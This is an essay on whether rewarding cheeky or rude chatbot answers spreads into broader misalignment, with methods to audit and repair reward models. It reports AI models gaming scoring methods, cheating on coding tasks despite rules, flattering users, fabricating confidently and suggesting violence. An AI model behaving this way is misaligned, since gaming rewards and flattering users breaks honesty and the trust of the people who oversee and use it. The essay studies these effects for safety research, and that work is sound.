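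The episode shows that rewarding a style can promote a quirk nobody asked for, and that the quirk can persist beyond the setting that produced it. It is much weaker evidence about transgressions, because a goblin metaphor can be out of place but breaks no rule and wrongs nobody. Human raters may also have played no part in producing the quirk.

### Why some habits stay put

Zhao and colleagues recreated the goblin habit in two small models to find out when such habits spread. They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 sets of instructions, using examples that always mentioned goblins. They then tested each copy under other instructions. They did the same with flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tasks, for a total of 120 trained models.

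Habits learned under the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other instructions. One model mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that instruction and in 51% under others. When the training instructions described a playful mentor, the habit appeared mostly under those instructions, at a rate 62 percentage points higher than under others. In general, the more the training instructions changed the model's internal state from its usual one, the less the habit spread (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

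By that result, a habit learned under a playful nerd persona should have stayed mostly within that persona, but OpenAI's spread. The later experiments suggest a possible reason. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no special instructions, then taught it the same habit again under a persona, the average difference between the persona and other settings fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled responses as general training examples might have had a similar effect at OpenAI, but this is a guess, because the small models learned the habit from examples, while OpenAI's began with a reward.

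Zhao and colleagues also mostly confined the habit to the setting where they had trained it, by adding a penalty for changing how the model behaved when it had no special instructions. Goblin mentions outside that setting fell from between 39% and 51% to about 5%, and the model kept the habit within it. A developer who wanted to offer a cheeky personality as an option could use the same method to keep it from appearing for other users.

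### Would small violations lead to larger ones?

A chatbot that swears too much is annoying, but it would be more serious if training on small transgressions made a model deceive people or give dangerous advice. Narrow training can have such effects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on topics unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these models suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

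Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, but they didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. The strongest preference on LMArena is for answers over refusals, even when the request is for forbidden content. Rewarding that preference would therefore probably make a chatbot more compliant, which is itself a problem, but not malicious in general.

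Insecure code can do real damage, so it is a poor model for cheek. Domingues and colleagues list several experiments with milder training data, including a 2025 experiment on harmless cheating. In its tasks, the model is shown how its answer will be scored, for instance by counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note, and it learns to exploit the scoring method. This minor cheating harms almost no one, yet it also produced some broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same kind of broader misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, in an independent replication with openly available tools.

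Training a model on bad manners alone seems to have a weaker effect. In an informal experiment, Bostock (2025) trained a model on harmless but scatological answers and got some broad misalignment (*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*). *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, also informal, trained a small Llama model on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swear words. The author read the 75 responses that an AI judge had rated worst and considered only 10 clearly malicious. The rest were mostly coarse, odd or selfish, much like the talk of someone who swears a lot.

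The AI judge had been marking the model down for swearing. It gave a very low score to a harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault because of the profanity in it. The bias weakened but persisted after the author switched judges and told the new one to ignore profanity, so automatic tests may exaggerate how far swearing leads to worse behaviour. There were still 10 malicious responses, compared with none from the untrained model, but that count comes from a single small model and one person's reading of the responses.

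### How much spreads, and in which models

Mild faults may spread more easily than serious ones. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to flatter users or to give unsafe advice on one subject and then tested them on others. Flattery carried over almost completely, so a model trained to flatter users who asked legal questions did the same nearly as often when the subject was finance or sport. Unsafe advice generally carried over less. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that flattery and confident fabrication appeared more strongly across subjects than malice did.

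In both cases, Mukherjee and colleagues could predict how often the habit would appear on new subjects from how often it appeared on the subject used in training. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the original habit. This is reassuring if the taste is slight, because a chatbot that has barely learned to tease should rarely tease on other subjects. It is less reassuring if heavy training has already turned the taste into a habit with a rate of 36%.

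A fault that spreads easily can also lead to other faults. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding any that the training had directly taught. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Models trained on one dataset of flattering answers scored 0.33 on average, more than twice the average for a dataset of incorrect financial advice.

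The models differed even more. Averaged over all the datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models moved least. That may mean newer models are harder to change with such training, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen instead moved so little because their training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Part of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability, since its performance on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points.

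### When trained character stays narrow

Some studies found that newly trained behaviour hardly spread to other kinds of task. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model on written rules, including one never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks. It learned to cheat on similar tasks despite the rule. On text tasks like the thank-you note, however, it still cheated less than the original model, so the rule seems to have kept some effect there.

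Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI found that mixing a small amount of training on traits such as honesty into ordinary training improved behaviour across dozens of tests, even when the examples came from a single domain. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that personas created by training are more robust than those created by instructions. Neither result is directly about cheek, but both are evidence against the view that trained character is always shallow. They also suggest that a developer could train against a bad habit without anticipating every setting where it might appear.

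Researchers disagree about why the results vary so much. One theory is that narrow training strengthens a persona, so a model that learns to cheat becomes more like a character who cheats. The swearing experiment fits this theory well, since its model came to resemble a foul-mouthed person more than a villain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the theory in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the spread is predictable from the training data, that different misaligned models share no general "misalignment direction" in their internal activity, and that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

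For small transgressions, the two accounts lead to similar practical advice, which is to look closely at what the winning responses have in common. If they are jokes and slang, a persona theorist and someone who looks only at the data would both expect a jokier chatbot. Both would have more reason to expect dishonesty elsewhere if the winning responses include bluffs and cheating.

Permission also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* found that cheating led to less misalignment elsewhere when the training instructions had presented it as acceptable. If the same is true of rudeness, training on an insult in a roast the user asked for should harm a chatbot's general behaviour less than training on the same insult at the end of a recipe. Nobody has tested this with responses that human raters chose, and a reward model that didn't take the user's request into account would score both insults alike.

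## How could a developer detect a reward for small transgressions?

A developer can look for a reward for small transgressions in the responses that raters compare, the raters' votes, the reward model's scores and the chatbot's behaviour during training. Checking all four is worthwhile because the reward model may not learn a preference that appears in the votes, and it can learn one that the raters barely had. Starting with the responses saves money, since an audit of insults can stop there if none of the responses contains an insult.

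### Label the breach as well as the tone

For each response, an annotator should record what kind of transgression it contains, whom it wrongs and whether the user asked for it. The last detail lets the later analysis separate requested roasts from unprompted insults.

A language model can do most of this labelling, but people need to check it. Findeis and colleagues had two people label 101 pairs of responses. The two agreed on which response showed a trait more 88% of the time on average, but found it harder to agree on whether a trait applied at all. For politeness they agreed on 78% of the pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, meaning that most of that agreement would be expected by chance. An audit of transgressions depends heavily on this harder judgment, because somebody has to decide whether "Even you can't ruin this one" is an insult.

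A random sample of 101 pairs is also too small for rare behaviour. Gemini labelled one response as more offensive than the other in 70 of 10,000 LMArena pairs, so 101 random pairs would contain fewer than one such case on average. When a behaviour is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can distort the measured win rate. Suppose an AI labeller catches 95% of the 70 real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,930 pairs. It would flag about 66 real cases and 99 false ones. If raters chose the more offensive response in 60% of the real cases and had no preference in the false ones, the measured win rate would be only 54%. For rare behaviour, people should therefore read every flagged pair, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the labeller missed.

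It also helps to use a second AI labeller from another company. When Findeis and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude, the measured difference between two families of models on a single trait typically changed by about 0.1 on their strength scale, and by as much as 0.54. Labellers can also favour whichever response they read first. The data page of Feedback Forensics, the same team's toolkit, lists newer AI labellers that judged each pair in both orders in November 2026. It also lists a set of votes that includes only the verdicts that were the same in both orders.

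### Check that the pairs differ

A developer can count the mixed pairs, in which only one response teases, before paying for any votes. This is possible because the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method for finding features need only the responses.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this kind of count on 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. Raters chose the response with lists or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

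If mixed pairs are scarce, the developer can have a model include a cheeky remark in one response of each pair. That guarantees a contrast, but a joke written to order may be worse than one the model would have made unprompted, so raters may reject the response because the joke is bad.

### Separate the remark from the model that made it

The next step is to estimate how the feature relates to raters' choices while controlling for other differences between the responses, including the easily overlooked difference in model strength. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 70% of the time whether or not either of them jokes, and A jokes in 30% of its responses while B jokes in 10%. Among the pairs with exactly one joke, A will have made the joke in 27 of every 34. The joking response will therefore win about 62% of those pairs, even though joking has no effect on raters' choices.

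A regression can remove this illusion by giving each model its own strength:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + βt + γd + κc)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models. The value of t is 1 if only the first response contains the transgression, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The variables d and c are the differences in length and correctness, and β is the within-model effect that the audit is meant to detect.

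HUMAINE, Prolific's large British and American study of chatbot preferences, shows how much adjusting for model strength matters. When all the votes were pooled, a response one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. After Prolific adjusted for model strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12. Against an otherwise equal rival, these ratios correspond to win rates of about 57% and 53%. On the logarithmic scale that reward models use, the effect of sycophancy shrank by about 60%. The effect of achieving the user's goal shrank less on that scale, with its odds ratio falling from 1.49 to 1.28.

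The fall from 1.33 to 1.12 implies that the more sycophantic models tended to win more often, for whatever reason. Prolific explains the fall by saying that some weak models happen to be sycophantic, but if sycophantic models usually lost, pooling would make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is, not more.

The within-model effect is the better estimate of how much raters like flattery itself. But a reward model's input doesn't identify the chatbot that wrote a response, so the model may learn something closer to the pooled effect, unless it can detect from the text the other qualities that made the stronger models win. Prolific warns that training on the pooled votes would optimise for a flattery bonus more than twice its real size.

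Controls can also remove too much. If a joke wins because it makes a response more engaging, holding engagement constant will hide the effect the developer wants to find. Controlling for length causes a milder form of the same problem, since a cheeky remark adds words. It makes sense to run the regression with and without each doubtful control and report both results. The safest way to control for correctness is to use questions with known answers.

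No regression can control for everything. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet equally well. In the paper's experiments, a model suggested reasons for people's choices between films or between answers to moral dilemmas, and people corrected those reasons. The corrections made the model better at predicting later choices.

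A developer could also ask raters whether a joke had influenced them, though their answers would be useful but incomplete. Movva's team compared raters' written explanations with the features its method had found in the same pair, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature. The figure was 33% for features chosen at random from those absent from the pair.

### Rewrite the responses and score them again

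A reward model will score any text, so a developer can add a cheeky remark to a plain response and see whether the score rises. Language models usually make these edits, and they tend to change more than they should.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem in *RATE*. They put typos into reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as though starting with a vowel had lowered its score by two points. Their solution is to have the new version rewritten to start with a vowel again, and to compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, and both scored −5.6. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

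The correction works if the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature. Neither condition is certain to hold for cheek. A model that adds an insult might also make the response chattier, while one that removes an insult might make it stiffer, so the errors wouldn't cancel out. The starting point may matter as well. Removing jokes from responses tests jokes that arose naturally, while adding them to plain responses tests jokes that may not fit. Reber and colleagues define a separate estimate for each case, and an audit should report both.

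The test also needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless paraphrases, because language models often react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. If a harmless paraphrase typically moves a score by 0.3 in either direction, a rise of 0.2 after one cheeky remark is not evidence of a reward for cheekiness. An average rise of 0.2 over a thousand such remarks would be strong evidence, provided the paraphrases showed no such rise.

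A change in score matters most when it changes which response wins. *DynaCF* (2026) takes the preferred response in a pair, neutralises surface properties such as tone and formatting, and checks whether it still beats the other response. A developer could do this with all the pairs that a cheeky response won. They would need to change how the method handles pairs with no valid rewrite, which *DynaCF* gives a sensitivity of zero. A limerick can't be rewritten plainly, for example, so the pairs that depend most on humour would be scored as if they didn't depend on it.

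People should read some of the rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two AI judges score, from 1 to 10, how well rewrites of 50 pairs changed the target feature and left the rest unchanged. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so its scores are a weak check.

People should also vote on the same minimal pairs, to show whether a bias comes from the raters or the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs per feature and three human judgments per pair. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was weakly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a reward model (0.36). The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. AI judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about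 50% for people.

A reward model can turn a weak pattern in its training data into a strong preference. Nobody has compared how often people and reward models choose responses that tease or swear. If people chose the cheeky version of a response half the time and the reward model chose it 70% of the time, giving the raters new instructions would not fix the difference.

### Follow the behaviour through training

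Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model's response to a feature doesn't show how a chatbot trained on its scores will behave. To find out, the developer has to save copies of the chatbot during training, give each copy the same prompts and count the transgressions.

The developer should include an instruction that invites the behaviour, such as a request to be playful, in half the prompts. If teasing becomes more common only with the instruction, the habit has stayed where the developer intended it. OpenAI knew that its model's goblin habit had spread because goblins turned up well outside the Nerdy setting.

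Detecting a change in rare behaviour again requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2% of responses, the developer needs about 2,300 responses from each copy.

The choice of prompts can also hide the problem. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts that they had filtered to remove offensive content, among other things. Gemini found no pair of responses in which one was more offensive than the other. Those prompts would make a chatbot look harmless even if it had learned to be rude to rude users, so an audit also needs some hostile prompts.

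The same comparison shows that traits can change quickly between releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions far more than GPT-4o did (a strength of 0.55). Gemini 3 Pro, its successor, did so slightly less than GPT-4o (−0.03). Claude's labels showed a similar drop, from 0.49 to 0.05.

Tracking shows when a habit grows but not which reward caused it, since companies often change several things at once. The most direct test is to do a short training run twice, once with the suspected reward and once without it.

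### The missing experiment

None of these checks can tell whether raters choose a cheeky response because it seems to come from more of an agent. An experiment could test that with three versions of the same correct answer, differing only in the last sentence. For the question about boiling an egg, they might end like this:

| Version | Closing remark |
|---|---|
| Plain | "You can eat it warm or cold." |
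| Cheeky | "Even you can't ruin this one." |
| Surprising but harmless | "Somewhere, a hen has started humming." |

All three remarks are about the same length, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. Before the experiment, a small group should rate many such remarks for surprise and funniness, and the researchers should keep only the sets in which the cheeky and harmless remarks score about equally on both. They would need dozens of questions, because a result from a single joke might apply only to that joke.

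One group would then compare two versions at a time and choose either the one they prefer or "no preference". A different group would rate how much agency each version seems to have, using the Perceived Agency scale without the statements that are true of any chatbot. A week later, both groups would repeat some of their judgments.

If raters simply like surprise, both odd remarks should beat the plain one by the same margin. If they like being teased, the cheeky remark should beat the other two. If the agency explanation is right, the cheeky versions should also get higher agency ratings, and the versions with the largest increases should win most often. A developer could also tell half the raters that the chatbot picks its closing remarks at random from a list. If those raters liked the insult as much as the others did, they could hardly be liking it because it seemed to come from an independent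 mind.

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real effect) at the 5% significance level, they need about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent comparisons, where p is the true win rate and 0.5 is the rate if raters have no preference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

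| Assumption | True win rate 55% | True win rate 52% |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of versions | 780 | 4,900 |
| Each of three pairs, corrected for testing all three | 1,040 | 6,500 |
| One pair of versions, with a fifth of the choices made at random | 1,220 | 7,700 |

These figures exclude ties, so the researchers would have to collect more votes. Several votes from one person also give less information than the same number from different people. If each person makes 20 choices and those choices have a correlation of 0.05, the researchers would need about 1,520 comparisons instead of 780. A university team could easily afford an experiment that can detect 55%. Detecting 52% costs much more, but a company may need to do it because training can turn even a preference that small into a frequent behavior.

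### Raters who contradict themselves

The repeat after a week is there because some votes may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical prompts and responses more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

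Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the results don't imply that most ratings are meaningless. PRISM's participants also saw up to four responses side by side, so the greeting may have scored 100 beside a dull response and 10 beside a good one.

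Wording can also change a judgment. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Ratings of such equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though there were only three pairs of requests.

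Random votes alone would only make a real effect look smaller. If a fifth of choices are random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 54%. The repeat session can measure the share of random choices. A person who chooses at random both times will make the same choice half the time, so if a share q of choices is random and the rest never change, people will repeat their choice in 1 − q/2 of cases. Agreement of 90% would mean that about a fifth of choices were random. Prolific plans a similar study to find out whether the choices it can't predict reflect stable tastes or noise.

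If raters choose the cheeky version less often when they repeat the comparison a week later, they may be unreliable, or the joke may be less funny the second time. A developer could help distinguish these explanations by also repeating some choices between the plain and harmless versions, and by giving some people new jokes of the same kind in the second session.

Removing inconsistent raters can also bias the data. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be mechanical, since someone who gives almost everything 100 will look very consistent. But if the raters who tolerate harmful requests also tolerate rudeness, a developer who drops them will change how insults are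 rated in the dataset, as well as how noisy the data is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so screening people in advance would not help much. They also say it is unknown whether filtering improves reward models, so an audit should give its results with and without the inconsistent raters.

### Repairs, and how they can remove good jokes

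If the audit finds an unwanted reward, the developer can change the votes, retrain the reward model or edit it. Movva and colleagues changed the votes by finding the LMArena pairs with the strongest contrast between a refusal and an unsafe answer, then swapping winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. After 1,000 swaps, a reward model trained on the votes picked the safe answer on 46.2% of the safety questions in a standard test, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss in other areas such as mathematics and following instructions. The model still got most of the safety questions wrong, but this is a large improvement for so few changes.

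The same swap would be risky with humour. Swapping a vote trains the reward model as if the rater had preferred the plain response, when they actually preferred the joke. With unsafe content, the developer may decide that safety matters more than the rater's preference, but overruling someone who liked a joke is harder to justify. A developer who swapped every strong case of "jokes instead of advice" could also penalise jokes that users had asked for.

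Leaving out the doubtful pairs is a milder change than reversing their votes. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) improved a reward model's safety by discarding the pairs that contributed least to it, without reversing any votes. If a developer discarded the pairs in which raters preferred an unrequested insult, the reward model would learn less strongly to reward such insults.

Retraining on new examples can overcorrect a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response contained more of an unwanted feature. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement about structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and disagreement about flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before retraining, the models had favoured structure about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less. Retraining could similarly make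 a reward model undervalue jokes if it already favoured them about as much as people do.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by editing only the reward model's last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score. The method uses rewritten responses to find the direction in that activity that goes with a feature such as length or confidence, then reduces that direction's influence on the score. Averaged across five reward models, accuracy on three tests of superficial bias rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an AI judge rated their answers about as good as before.

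For each new dataset, *BiasReducer* chooses what to edit by how strongly each feature affects the scores, without using data on which responses people preferred, so it can't distinguish an unwanted influence from a deserved one. If a developer added humour to its list and ran it on requests for limericks, humour would probably have a strong influence on the scores, and the method might remove that influence even though it is deserved there.

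A developer could keep a separate set of prompts that ask for jokes, roasts or a villain's speech. After any repair, the funnier responses to those prompts should win as often as before, while responses with unrequested insults should win less often.

For jokes that some people like and others don't, a user setting may work better than changing the model for everyone. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the raters in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, although the majority clearly preferred lists. When they let the weight on that feature vary from person to person, they could predict the raters' other choices slightly better. A developer could similarly let each user adjust harmless teasing, but not cheating or bluffing.
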